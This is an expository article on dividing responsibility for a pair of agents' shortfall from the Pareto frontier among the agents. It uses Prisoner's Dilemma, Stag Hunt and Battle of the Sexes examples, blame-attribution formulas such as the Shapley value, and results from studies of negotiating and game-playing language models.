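# Attributing a pair's distance from the Pareto frontier to individual agents

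## What a pair loses, and why one pair cannot show whose loss it is

When two agents bargain, trade or share a task, the result depends on what both of them do, and often another result would have been better for both. Two flatmates who split the chores by haggling over each one separately may both end up with jobs that the other would have minded less. Attribution is the attempt to work out how much of the pair's loss belongs to each agent. This is difficult whether the agents are people, firms or AI systems, because the loss comes from how the two agents' behaviour combines, and the pair receives only a single score.

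In *Mind or Message?* (2026), 160 pairs of AI agents negotiated, and 96.2% of them reached agreement, after about six turns on average. Only 0.7% of the agreements were Pareto-optimal, meaning that neither side could have done better without hurting the other, and the average deal lost 20.5% of the value available to the two sides together. On one issue both sides wanted the same outcome and only had to notice this, yet they missed it in 76.6% of the deals. That percentage would be the same whether one agent kept quiet about its preference or the other failed to ask.

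Losses can be smaller. The supply-chain negotiations in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) fell 4.56 percentage points short of full efficiency overall, and flagship models fell only 1.11 points short. Of the overall loss, 1.11 points came from failed negotiations, 0.56 from irrational agreements and 2.89 from poor contract terms. Dividing the loss by agent rather than by type of mistake requires additional methods, which are easiest to develop in very small games.

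### Three small games

A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines a strategy as a complete programme of play, which fixes how an agent responds to whatever the others might do. Machine learning researchers use "policy" for much the same thing, a rule that gives an action, or the probability of each action, for every situation the agent can meet. A payoff table lists both agents' payoffs for every combination of choices, with A's payoff first. The payoffs below come from *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026), in which pairs of language models played each game for 50 rounds.

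**Prisoner's Dilemma**

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* traces puzzles like this to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who discussed them at the Rand Corporation in 1950. Albert Tucker added the story of two arrested robbers. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both confess than if both stay silent. The table has the same structure. Defecting yields 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector, so two agents who each follow their own interest get 1 each.

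**Stag Hunt**

| | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| A hunts stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A hunts hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

In Rousseau's story, two hunters can bring down a stag together, or either can catch a hare alone. The stag is the better meal, so neither has a reason to abandon a partner who is hunting it. The obstacle is risk, since a hunter who goes for the stag alone gets nothing.

**Battle of the Sexes**

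| | B chooses opera | B chooses football |
|---|---|---|
| A chooses opera | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| A chooses football | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

A couple, A and B, want to spend the evening together. A prefers the opera and B prefers the football, but both would rather go to either one together than go out separately.

### Measuring the shortfall

The Pareto frontier is the set of feasible outcomes in which neither agent can gain without the other losing. In the Stag Hunt, only the outcome where both players hunt the stag is on the frontier. In the Battle of the Sexes, both outcomes where the players make the same choice are on it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, every outcome except mutual defection is on it. Mutual cooperation stays on the frontier even if the players may randomise independently, because its payoff of 3 is at least the average of 5 and 0, the payoffs when only one player defects. The Stanford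 Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this test for symmetric games.

How far off the frontier is a given outcome? One answer starts from a joint score, a single number for judging the pair, such as the sum of the two payoffs. The shortfall is the best attainable joint score minus the one the pair reached. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, write it as

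Δ = J(π*) − J(π),

where π stands for the policies the agents actually followed, π* for the best pair of policies and J for the expected return. Their agents share one reward, so J comes with the problem. Where each agent has its own payoffs, somebody has to choose J, and the sum is the usual choice. Mutual defection then falls short by 6 − 2 = 4, two hare hunters by 8 − 6 = 2, and a mismatched couple by 3.

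The other answer is the largest amount that both agents could still gain at once. Elahi, Kocaoglu and Ghasemi (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Multi-Objective Bandits*, use this measure, the Pareto gap, for learning problems in which every choice brings several rewards. The gap of an outcome is the largest ε for which some feasible outcome is better by at least ε on every reward. If the rewards are the two agents' payoffs, mutual defection has a gap of 2, because both agents could have received 3 instead of 1. Every outcome on the frontier has a gap of zero, but so do a few outcomes off it, where one agent could gain while the other's payoff stayed the same.

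One-sided defection shows how the two measures can differ. The payoffs 5 and 0 add up to 5, which is 1 short of the best total. But every other outcome gives the defector less than 5, so this outcome lies on the frontier and its gap is zero. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (Gonczarowski and Segev, 2024) gives a traffic example in which one driver has a road alone while all the others crowd onto a second road. This arrangement can be Pareto efficient and still have a very high total driving time. Both measures also depend on how payoffs are scaled. Multiplying one individual's payoffs by a positive constant leaves that individual's preferences unchanged, as Gonczarowski and Segev point out. But doubling A's payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma would give A's one-sided defection the highest total in the table, 10 against 9 for mutual cooperation.

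*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), a study of AI negotiators, reports both the sum of the two sides' utilities and the distance to the nearest Pareto-efficient contract. The choice of measure matters less when a price can move value between the sides one for one, because the frontier is then a straight line along which the total is constant. If a deal's total is 4 short of that constant, each side could gain 2. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) scores AI buyers and sellers against such a line. Counting near misses, Claude reached it 21.2% of the time and GPT-5.4 14.5%, but both had the same rate of deals that were efficient and fair, 8.1%. Attribution concerns the value that neither side got, which is separate from how the sides split their gains. *PieArena* (2026) likewise scores the "total pie" separately from each side's share.

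### Who could have repaired the outcome

To relate the pair's loss to each agent, we can measure the most the joint score could rise if only A changed its policy and B's stayed fixed. This is A's unilateral gain, Δ_A, and B's gain, Δ_B, is defined the same way. Triantafyllou and colleagues call this quantity an agent's marginal inefficiency. The table uses the sum of the payoffs as the joint score and gives both gains for every outcome that falls short of the highest total, leaving out mirror images.

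| Outcome | Payoffs | Shortfall Δ | Pareto gap | Δ_A | Δ_B | Δ − Δ_A − Δ_B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A defects, B cooperates | 5, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Opera and football | 0, 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | −3 |
| Two hare hunters | 3, 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | −2 |
| A hunts stag, B hunts hare | 0, 3 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 5 | −3 |

When A defects and B cooperates, only A can raise their total payoff by changing its move. If A cooperated, the total would rise from 5 to 6. B could only switch to defecting, which would lower the total to 2.

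After a mismatch in the Battle of the Sexes, either agent could have recovered the whole loss by going where the other went. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos had two copies of one model, Qwen2.5-32B, play the game for 50 rounds with the randomness in their answers turned off. Both copies alternated between opera and football, but out of step, so they missed each other in every round and scored a total of zero. If either copy had shifted its sequence by one round while the other's moves stayed the same, the pair would have matched nearly every time. But holding the other copy's policy fixed would not guarantee the same moves, because in a repeated game a policy can respond to what the partner did earlier. Only a rerun would show whether the other copy kept alternating.

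The opposite problem arises when both agents hunt hare. If only one switches to stag, that agent gets 0 and the total falls from 6 to 3. Both unilateral gains are therefore zero, even though the pair is 2 short of the Pareto frontier.

The agents' unilateral gains need not add up to the loss. The loss minus the sum of these gains is the interaction remainder, shown in the last column of the table. It is positive when both agents must change to recover the loss, and negative when either could recover much of it alone, because the sum then counts the same points twice. Triantafyllou and colleagues note that under a rule that sets each agent's share of the loss equal to its unilateral gain, the shares can add up to more than the whole loss, and they can be very small when the task requires coordination. Making the shares add up to the loss requires deciding what to do with the remainder. One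 option is the Shapley value, which averages over the orders in which the agents could be corrected.

The last two rows of the table show problems with measuring unilateral gain on the total. After mutual defection, either agent could have raised the total by 3, but only by cooperating with a defector and taking 0 instead of 1. Neither could have made both better off alone. The measure doesn't reflect the loss to the agent who switches. It also attributes 3 points to the lone stag hunter, A, for not hunting hare, which few people would accept as a description of what went wrong. The Pareto gap is a more natural measure in that case because it closes if B joins the hunt and stays at 1 if A switches to hare.

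### Why one pairing is not enough

The analysis so far relied on a payoff table, which includes the results of choices the agents did not make. A record of a real interaction fills in only one cell of that table. Suppose we know only that a pair fell 4 short. That shortfall may combine an individual effect of A, which A would carry from partner to partner, an individual effect of B, and a pair-specific effect found only in this combination. Listing the effects in that order, 4 + 0 + 0, 0 + 4 + 0, 2 + 2 + 0 and 0 + 0 + 4 all fit the record. Running the same pair a hundred more times would measure the total more precisely but would not show how it splits among the three effects.

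Psychologists who study pairs of people have the same problem. Malloy (2022), in *ARRMA*, separates how a person acts towards partners in general, what a person draws out of partners in general, and how one person responds to one particular partner. Malloy writes that none of these can be estimated when two people respond only to one another. Scoring the two people separately doesn't solve this, because A's response to B mixes all three components and B's response to A brings in three more. Adding partners helps, for instance in a round robin of at least four people in which everyone meets everyone else.

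Lekeas and Stamatopoulos had two language models, Llama-3-70B and the much smaller Llama-3-8B, play the Prisoner's Dilemma, answering with a single word each round. The pair settled into mutual defection and lost close to 4 points per round. The two models look equally at fault from that pairing alone, but their results with other partners link the loss to Llama-3-8B. It ended in mutual defection with every partner, including a copy of itself, while Llama-3-70B cooperated in every round with a copy of itself and with each of two large Qwen models.

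The loss follows the small model, at least in this version of the game. When the researchers presented the same payoffs as a neutral task, without naming the game, the small model's cooperation with a copy of itself rose from 2% to 100%, again with randomness switched off. An individual effect is an average over a particular set of partners and a particular way of posing the task, so it can change when either does.

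Sometimes there may be little individual effect to find. *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate* (Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok, 2024) describes a game in which two agents get 2 each if both choose one option, 1 each if both choose the other, and nothing if they differ. Two learners can settle on 1 each even though each does about as well as any fixed choice would have done against its partner's play. The paper therefore defines compatibility as a property of two agents playing together.

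The missing information can come from pairing the agents with other partners, or from a counterfactual for the pair itself, in which a reference policy replaces A and the interaction is run again with the same B and the same task. The counterfactual measures A's effect in that pair directly, but the result depends on the choice of reference policy. For example, if B is committed to hunting hare, a reference policy that hunts stag flawlessly would lower the pair's total.

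### What "responsible" can mean

People disagree about who is responsible for a pair's loss partly because "responsible" has several meanings. It can mean that an agent could have improved this outcome, does worse across partners, or broke a norm or a promise. For the pair of Llama models, each meaning gives a different answer.

In any single round of mutual defection, either model could have raised the total by 3 points by cooperating, so they were equally able to improve the outcome. Over all 50 rounds, the small model could probably have improved it more. If it had cooperated throughout, the larger model would most likely have kept cooperating too, as it did with its other cooperative partners, and the pair would have recovered all 4 points per round. If the larger model had cooperated throughout while the small model kept defecting, the pair would have recovered 3 points per round, and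 the larger model would have scored nothing. Both models could therefore have reduced the loss, although the comparison across partners implicates only the small model.

Showing that an agent broke a promise requires evidence other than the pair's distance from the frontier. To explain Hobbes, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who accepts a neighbour's help with building a house, promises to help with the neighbour's house in return, and breaks the promise once the first house is built. If the payoffs are those of the Prisoner's Dilemma, this is one-sided defection, which lies on the frontier and lowers the pair's total payoff by only one point, even though the wrong is clear. Two hare hunters who never agreed on anything lose twice as much without wronging each other. The language models exchanged no messages, and each was prompted to maximise its own cumulative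 payoff, so neither broke a promise and the defector followed its instructions.

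## Formulas that divide the loss between the agents

The agents' unilateral gains often do not add up to the shortfall, so a complete division needs a rule for the interaction remainder. Triantafyllou and colleagues compared five formulas that treat this remainder differently, in a setting where any number of agents act over many steps and share one reward. They call an agent's share its "blame", but the formulas use only the joint scores that different combinations of policies would produce, not the agents' intentions or promises.

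### Five formulas

All five start from a quantity that the paper calls marginal inefficiency. Take any group of agents S, let its members choose the best policies they can together, and keep everyone else's policy fixed. The group's marginal inefficiency is the resulting rise in the joint score:

Δ_S = J(best policies for S, others unchanged) − J(π^b),

where π^b stands for the policies that the agents actually followed. For a group of one, this is the unilateral gain. For the group of all agents, it is the shortfall Δ. A pair therefore has three such numbers, Δ_A, Δ_B and Δ, while a team of four has 15.

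The simplest formula, marginal contribution, sets each agent's share equal to its unilateral gain. It misses any loss that only a joint change could repair. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) describes a lake with 100 fishermen, where the fish will die out if at least 10 fishermen overfish. All 100 overfish, so no single fisherman could have saved the fish, and every unilateral gain is zero.

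Max-efficient rationality assigns as much of the shortfall as possible to the agents without letting any group's shares add up to more than that group could have recovered by itself. If several divisions reach this maximum, a tie-breaking rule is needed.

The Shapley value calculation starts with every agent's policy fixed and frees the agents one at a time. At each step, the freed agents choose the joint policy that works best with the policies still fixed, and the agent just freed is credited with the rise in the joint score. An agent's Shapley share is its average credit over all possible orders.

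The Banzhaf index averages the same rises as the Shapley value, but with different weights. It gives equal weight to every group of other agents that might already be free, whereas the Shapley weights depend on the size of the group. For two agents the results are the same, because the only possible groups are the empty group and the partner alone, and both formulas give each a weight of one half.

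Triantafyllou and colleagues added their own formula, average participation. For every group, it divides Δ_S equally among the pivotal members, then averages over all groups. An agent is pivotal if freeing it would raise the joint score for at least one combination of other free agents.

The formulas give different results for the two hare hunters from the Stag Hunt, who fell 2 points short. Marginal contribution and max-efficient rationality assign no loss to either hunter. The Shapley value and the Banzhaf index assign 1 point to each, and average participation assigns a third of a point to each. If one agent hunts stag while the other hunts hare, marginal contribution assigns 8 points in total, although the pair lost only 5.

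### What each formula guarantees

Triantafyllou and colleagues judge the formulas by seven properties. A dash in the table means that the formula does not guarantee the property.

| Property | Meaning | Max-efficient rationality | Marginal contribution | Shapley value | Banzhaf index | Average participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | The shares never add up to more than the shortfall | yes | – | yes | – | yes |
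| Efficiency | The shares add up to exactly the shortfall | – | – | yes | – | weaker form |
| Rationality | No group's shares exceed what that group could have recovered | yes | – | – | – | – |
| Symmetry | Agents whose changes would help equally get equal shares | – | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Invariance | An agent whose change would never help gets nothing | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Contribution monotonicity | An agent's share depends only on what it would add to each group, and never falls when these amounts rise | – | yes | yes | yes | – |
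| Performance monotonicity | An agent's share never rises when it adopts a policy that does at least as well with the same partners | – | yes | – | – | weaker form |

Peyton Young proved in 1985 that the Shapley value is the only formula that satisfies efficiency, symmetry and contribution monotonicity. This explains much of its popularity. Friedenberg and Halpern rely on the same theorem when they divide a group's blame among its members.

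A complete division requires efficiency, but efficiency is also the property most open to objection. Friedenberg and Halpern mention Cooper's 1968 argument about collective responsibility, which uses the example of a stew. Its flavour comes from how the ingredients combine, and nobody can say how much of it is due to any one of them. The hare hunters' loss seems to be of this kind, since neither hunter could have recovered any of it alone. Their shares of 1 each follow from requiring that the shares add up to 2 and that identical agents get the same share. This is a reasonable convention for splitting the loss, but it does not identify a part that either hunter caused separately.

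### The Shapley share for two agents

With two agents there are only two orders. If A is free first, A's rise is Δ_A. If B is free first, B recovers Δ_B, and freeing A then brings in the rest, Δ − Δ_B. A's share is the average of the two:

φ_A = ½Δ_A + ½(Δ − Δ_B) = Δ_A + I/2,

where I = Δ − Δ_A − Δ_B is the interaction remainder. Each agent's share is its own unilateral gain plus half the remainder, which lowers the share when the remainder is negative. It also follows that the two shares differ by exactly as much as the two unilateral gains. If the gains are equal, the formula splits the loss evenly.

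Writing the formula in terms of joint scores makes its meaning clearer. A's share is the sum of

- half of (the best score anyone could reach with B − the actual score), and
- half of (the best score overall − the best score any partner could reach with A).

The first half measures A's failure to adapt to this partner. The second measures the limit that A's policy puts on the joint score with any partner, and it does not depend on what B did. The next table applies the formula to the outcomes of the three small games, again using the sum of the payoffs as the joint score.

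| Outcome | A: adaptation | A: ceiling | A's share | B: adaptation | B: ceiling | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A defects, B cooperates | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Opera and football | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Two hare hunters | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both defect | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| A hunts stag, B hunts hare | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 3.5 |

The couple who miss each other and the two hare hunters both split their loss evenly, but for opposite reasons. The couple's whole loss comes from failing to adapt to each other. Going to the opera doesn't lower the pair's ceiling, because the total would reach its maximum of 3 if the partner went there too. The hare hunters have adapted to each other perfectly, since 6 is the best total anyone can reach with a hare hunter. Their whole loss comes from their ceilings, which are 2 points below the best total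 of 8.

When A hunts stag and B hunts hare, most of the loss goes to B, but A still gets 1.5 points. A's policy allows the best total, so A's ceiling half is zero and all 1.5 points are for not switching to hare. This may seem unfair to A, the only agent who tried for the better outcome. Triantafyllou and colleagues accept that judging agents only by results can have such consequences. In their example, one driver ignores a stop sign but could not have avoided the collision that follows, while the other obeys the law but could probably have avoided it by speeding. The law-abiding driver then gets more of the blame.

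In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, Mu and Najib (2026) divide the probability of a bad outcome in the same way. In their main example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction. The road is slippery, so a car that brakes may still fail to stop, with probability 0.2 for the first car and 0.6 for the second. If both brake, they crash with probability 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. If neither brakes, they are certain to crash, so the avoidable part of the risk is 0.88. Braking would have reduced the risk by 0.8 for the first car alone and by 0.4 for the second alone. Together these reductions exceed the avoidable risk by 0.32. Subtracting half of this excess from each reduction gives the first car a share of 0.64 and the second a share of 0.24. Both cars made the same choice, but the first has the larger share because it was better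 able to stop.

All of these calculations require scores for combinations that never occurred. Triantafyllou and colleagues calculate them from a complete model of the environment. Without such a model, the usual method is to change part of the system, rerun it and compare the results, as *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains for teams of language models. The Shapley calculation in *MACIE* (2025) uses a fixed baseline policy, so the reference policy need not be the best one available.

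### How a better policy can increase an agent's share

Suppose two agents share a reward of 10 if both go left, 2 if both go right, and nothing if they differ. If A goes left and B goes right, the pair gets nothing, which is 10 short of the maximum. A could have raised the reward to 2 by going right, and B could have raised it to 10 by going left. The Shapley shares of the loss are 1 for A and 9 for B.

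If A adapts and also goes right, the reward rises from 0 to 2 and the shortfall drops to 8. Neither agent can now raise the reward alone, so each is assigned 4 of the shortfall. A's share has risen from 1 to 4 even though A did what a good partner of B should do.

The two halves of the formula show why. A's adaptation half fell from 1 to 0, as it should. But its ceiling half rose from 0 to 4, because A's old policy would have allowed a score of 10 with a partner who went left, and its new policy allows at most 2 with any partner. This is defensible as a description, since always going right does limit what any partner can achieve, but it creates a perverse incentive. If A subtracted its share from the reward, it would get −1 for going left and −2 for going right, so it would keep missing B. This matters in practice when agents take their shares into account. Mu and Najib, for example, calculate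 stable strategies for agents who trade their own reward against their degree of responsibility.

Changing the formula does not remove the conflict. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no formula can have efficiency, symmetry, invariance and performance monotonicity all at once. Their proof uses a game in which each agent picks 0, 1 or 2, and both receive the same reward:

| | B picks 0 | B picks 1 | B picks 2 |
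|---|---|---|---|
| A picks 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 2 |
| A picks 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| A picks 2 | 2 | 0.9 | 2 |

At first both agents pick 0 and the pair loses 2. Either agent could recover all of it by switching to 2, so symmetry requires equal shares. Efficiency requires the shares to add up to 2, so each agent gets 1.

Then A switches to 1 while B stays at 0. The reward rises to 0.9 and the loss falls to 1.1. As long as A picks 1, B's choice makes no difference. If A were free to pick 2, the pair would reach the maximum even if B stayed at 0. Freeing B therefore never helps, so B's share must be zero by invariance, and A's share must be the whole 1.1 by efficiency. A has raised the reward, yet its share of the loss has gone up from 1 to 1.1, which violates performance monotonicity.

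This argument applies to every formula with the first three properties. The left-right game shows only that the Shapley value lacks the fourth property, because the agents' unilateral gains in that game differ at the start and symmetry does not determine their shares.

No formula can therefore have all four properties. Marginal contribution lacks efficiency. Average participation has only weaker forms of efficiency and performance monotonicity. Its shares add up to the average of Δ_S over all groups, which is usually less than the shortfall, and its guarantee about better policies holds only while the same agents remain pivotal. In the left-right game, the same agents remain pivotal when A adapts, and A's share under average participation falls from about 2.3 to 1.3. In the game from the proof, B stops being pivotal when A switches, so the guarantee does not apply, although A's share still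 falls from 1 to 0.73. If the rewards of 0.9 were 0.1 instead, A's share would rise from 1 to about 1.27, because A would no longer split the pair's joint loss with B.

Triantafyllou and colleagues also tested the formulas in a simulation where two agents steer one character across a grid of 64 cells. Reaching the goal earns 1 point, and entering one of the worst cells loses 0.5. The first agent chooses the moves but makes mistakes. The second can override it with the move that would be best for an agent acting alone, but each override subtracts 0.05 points. The researchers trained the second agent on a model of the first and varied how often the first agent chose well in that model.

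The second agent does best when its model of its partner is correct, so a formula that encourages good adaptation should give it its smallest share of the loss in that case. Marginal contribution and average participation did this, as did max-efficient rationality, which assigned the second agent the same share as marginal contribution in this task. The Shapley value and the Banzhaf index did not, probably because half of each depends on the best score the second agent could reach with any other partner. Overrides that are worthwhile with a careless partner would be wasted on a perfect one, so adapting well to the first agent can lower that best score.

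This is tolerable if we use the Shapley value to divide a loss that has already occurred, because the policies are fixed, but probably not if we plan to train or pay agents according to their shares.

### When several agents have to change

The Shapley value has a clearer advantage when a repair requires coordination. In a second simulation by Triantafyllou and colleagues, four agents move through a graph and choose its upper or lower level at each step. The team earns 1 point if enough agents choose the lower level and loses 1 otherwise. All four always choose the upper level, so the team loses a point every time.

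The agents' choices carry weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4. The researchers required a total weight of 1, 7, 9 or 10 on the lower level, so that at least one, two, three or all four agents, respectively, would have to change. The weights and thresholds determine the total percentage of the loss that each formula assigns, which the table shows.

| Fewest agents who must change | Max-efficient rationality | Marginal contribution | Shapley value | Banzhaf index | Average participation |
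|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 400 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 125 | 33 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 75 | 13 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 50 | 7 |

When any one agent could fix the problem, marginal contribution assigns the full loss to each of the four agents. When at least two must change, marginal contribution and max-efficient rationality both assign nothing. The Banzhaf index assigns too little in some cases and too much in another. Average participation never assigns more than the full loss, but it assigns less of it as more agents have to change together. Only the Shapley value assigns exactly the full loss in every case.

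It also divides the loss sensibly within the team. With a threshold of 7, the agent with weight 4 gets seven twelfths of the loss, because no group can reach 7 without it. The agent with weight 3 gets a quarter, and the other two get a twelfth each. With a threshold of 9, the three heaviest agents must all change, so each gets a third. The agent with weight 1 gets nothing, since its choice can never decide whether the team reaches 9.

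### When the policies are uncertain

The formulas assume that the agents' policies are known, but an observer usually has only a limited record of their behaviour. In both simulations, calculating the shares from an estimate of the policies typically assigned too much of the loss to an agent, and the excess grew with the uncertainty.

Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a safeguard named after the English jurist William Blackstone, who held that letting ten guilty people escape is better than making one innocent person suffer. An estimate is Blackstone-consistent if it never gives an agent a larger share than the same formula would give if the policies were known. To achieve this, they calculate each agent's share under every joint policy that fits the record and keep that agent's smallest share.

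In the left-right game, suppose we know that B went right but not which way A went. The Shapley shares are 1 for A and 9 for B if A went left, and 4 for each if A went right. Each agent's Blackstone-consistent share is the lower of its two possible shares, which is 1 for A and 4 for B. These add up to 5, although the pair lost either 8 or 10. A less cautious method uses the possibility with the highest joint score, which here is that both went right, and assigns 4 to each agent. The total of 8 cannot exceed the true loss, but A's share is 3 points too high if A went left.

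In the simulations, the Blackstone-consistent Shapley value never assigned any agent too much of the loss, but it assigned less as uncertainty grew. It also took about 92 seconds to calculate for the four-agent graph, compared with 2 seconds for the simple estimate. Among the Blackstone-consistent versions of the five formulas, average participation stayed closest to the shares it would give with known policies. The Shapley value assigned more of the loss in total, while max-efficient rationality and marginal contribution fell to zero even with small errors. The researchers warn that assigning too little is also harmful, because agents who face smaller penalties have less reason to improve.

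### Single outcomes

So far the joint score has been an average over everything that could happen under the agents' policies, but after a particular failure, people often want to know which decisions led to it. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) bases an agent's responsibility on the actions that were critical to one specific outcome. The simplest test is whether the outcome would still have occurred without the action. This can mislead when agents respond to each other, because an action may seem critical only in a situation that the other agent's policy would never have produced. The researchers proposed a stricter definition and tested it on the card game Goofspiel. The largest total change in the players' degrees of responsibility after correcting for such cases was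 between 50% and 112%, depending on the method used to assign responsibility.

A later method follows the effect of one decision through the rest of the interaction. In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) simulated a clinician and an AI assistant treating a patient with sepsis. For one run in which the treatment failed, they estimated an 82% chance that it would have succeeded if the clinician had overridden the assistant at step 10. About 46% of this effect came from how the clinician and the assistant would have acted afterwards, and 54% from the change in the patient's condition. The method then uses the Shapley value to divide the 46% between the clinician and the assistant.

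These results depend on more than observed behaviour, because causal models that fit the same behaviour can predict different outcomes for actions the agents did not take. Both papers therefore need additional assumptions to choose between such models.

### When the agents want different things

Triantafyllou and colleagues developed the five formulas for agents who share a reward, but most negotiators and traders don't share one. We can still compute the formulas for them by using the sum of the payoffs as the joint score, but a change that raises the sum may hurt the agent who makes it.

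Mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma is the clearest case, because an agent who switches to cooperation while the other defects raises the total by 3 but loses 1 point. If this switch counts as an available repair, each agent's unilateral gain is 3 and the interaction remainder is −2. Each agent is assigned half the remainder, so each Shapley share is 3 − 1 = 2.

Suppose instead that a repair must leave neither agent worse off. Neither agent can make such a repair alone, so both unilateral gains are zero. Together they can move to mutual cooperation, which benefits both and raises the total by 4. The remainder is therefore 4, and each agent's share is 0 + 2 = 2.

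The two cases have identical shares but need different repairs. In the first, either agent could have recovered three quarters of the loss alone. In the second, changing one agent achieves nothing, and the pair needs some way to change together. The shares are the same because the formula splits the loss evenly whenever the unilateral gains are equal. They are therefore much more informative alongside Δ_A, Δ_B and I.

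Friedenberg and Halpern offer a compromise between the two counts, in which the cost of acting differently reduces an agent's blame without removing it. They multiply the effect of a change by (N − c)/N, where c is the extra cost of the change and N sets how much costs matter and is larger than any cost involved. In one of their examples, a committee of seven rejects a bill that needs four votes. A member who voted no gets a blame score of 0.073 if changing sides would have cost 2,000, and 0.120 if it would have cost 500, with otherwise the same beliefs. The score for the whole committee is 0.390 in both cases.

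They apply the discount to probabilities, but the same idea can be applied to payoffs. After mutual defection, an agent that cooperates alone loses 1 point, so its unilateral gain would be 3(N − 1)/N. This is close to 3 if N is large and close to 0 if N is barely above 1. Neither agent loses points by moving to mutual cooperation, so the shortfall stays at 4 and each agent's Shapley share stays at 2 for any N.

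Changing the joint score can change the agents' shares. When A hunts stag and B hunts hare, only B can reduce the Pareto gap. Dividing this gap instead of the lost total therefore assigns all of it to B and none to A, which seems fairer. But dividing the gap gives a strange result for mutual defection. Either agent could close the gap entirely by cooperating and taking 0, because one-sided defection lies on the Pareto frontier, but that agent would be worse off.

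## Agents that do well separately and badly together

Choosing a joint score is even harder when the agents disagree about it. Each may have learned a sensible rule for choosing among efficient outcomes, and may do well with partners that follow the same rule. If the two rules pick different outcomes, both agents can end up with nothing, and it is unclear whether either did anything wrong.

### Normative disagreement

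*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies games with several efficient equilibria that the players rank differently. A Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, is a pair of policies where neither player can gain by changing only their own. Its simplest example is an asymmetric Battle of the Sexes, in which the players choose between two concerts.

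| | B chooses Bach | B chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| A chooses Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| A chooses Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both matching outcomes are on the Pareto frontier, so choosing between them requires a welfare function, which ranks outcomes by combining the two payoffs. Four well-known welfare functions give three different answers.

| Welfare function | Aim | Payoffs it selects |
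|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | The largest sum | 4, 1 |
| Egalitarian | The best result for the worse-off player | 2, 2 |
| Nash | The largest product of the players' gains | 3, 1.5 (a coin toss between the concerts) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Gains in proportion to the most each player could get | 3, 1.5 |

All four rules are impartial, meaning that their rankings stay the same if the players swap places. None has every property that theorists find attractive. For example, rescaling one player's payoffs can change the utilitarian and egalitarian choices, and a player can end up with less under the Nash and utilitarian rules when there is more to share. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes choosing between the last two rules in the table as a choice of axiom, which a better optimiser could not settle. In its example of two agents dividing a pie, the risk-neutral agent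 gets a smaller share under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule than under the Nash rule.

Stastny and colleagues use the term "normative disagreement" for cases where independently trained agents follow conflicting welfare functions. Not every demand for a particular equilibrium reflects such a disagreement. If one equilibrium gave the two players 15 and 10 and the other gave them 1 and 11, the second would have a lower total, more inequality and a worse result for the worse-off player. No impartial welfare function would prefer it, so we could fault a player for insisting on it without taking sides.

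In the concert game, we can't divide the loss between the agents without favoring one welfare rule over another. Suppose A is utilitarian and goes to Bach, while B is egalitarian and goes to Stravinsky. If the joint score is the sum of the payoffs, the Shapley shares of the loss are 2 for A and 3 for B. If it is the smaller payoff, they are 1.5 for A and 0.5 for B. In both cases, the agent whose rule differs from the joint score gets the larger share. The product of the payoffs gives equal shares, but using it means adopting the Nash rule, which neither agent follows.

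### Why a fair coin settles symmetric games

The ordinary Battle of the Sexes is symmetric, meaning that for every attainable pair of payoffs, the reverse pair is also attainable. If both partners can see a fair coin toss, they can go to the opera on heads and to the football on tails. Each then has an expected payoff of 1.5, the total is as high as it can be, and neither gains by ignoring the coin, since that means going out alone. Stastny and colleagues point out that all impartial welfare functions select this solution. In the concert game, a fair coin gives expected payoffs of 3 and 1.5, which a utilitarian and an egalitarian would both reject.

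In a repeated game, players can take turns instead of using the coin. *The Coordination Gap* (2026) makes this point about the Battle of the Exes, a related game in which players get nothing unless they choose different actions, and one of the two actions has a higher payoff. In that game, alternating is both efficient and fair.

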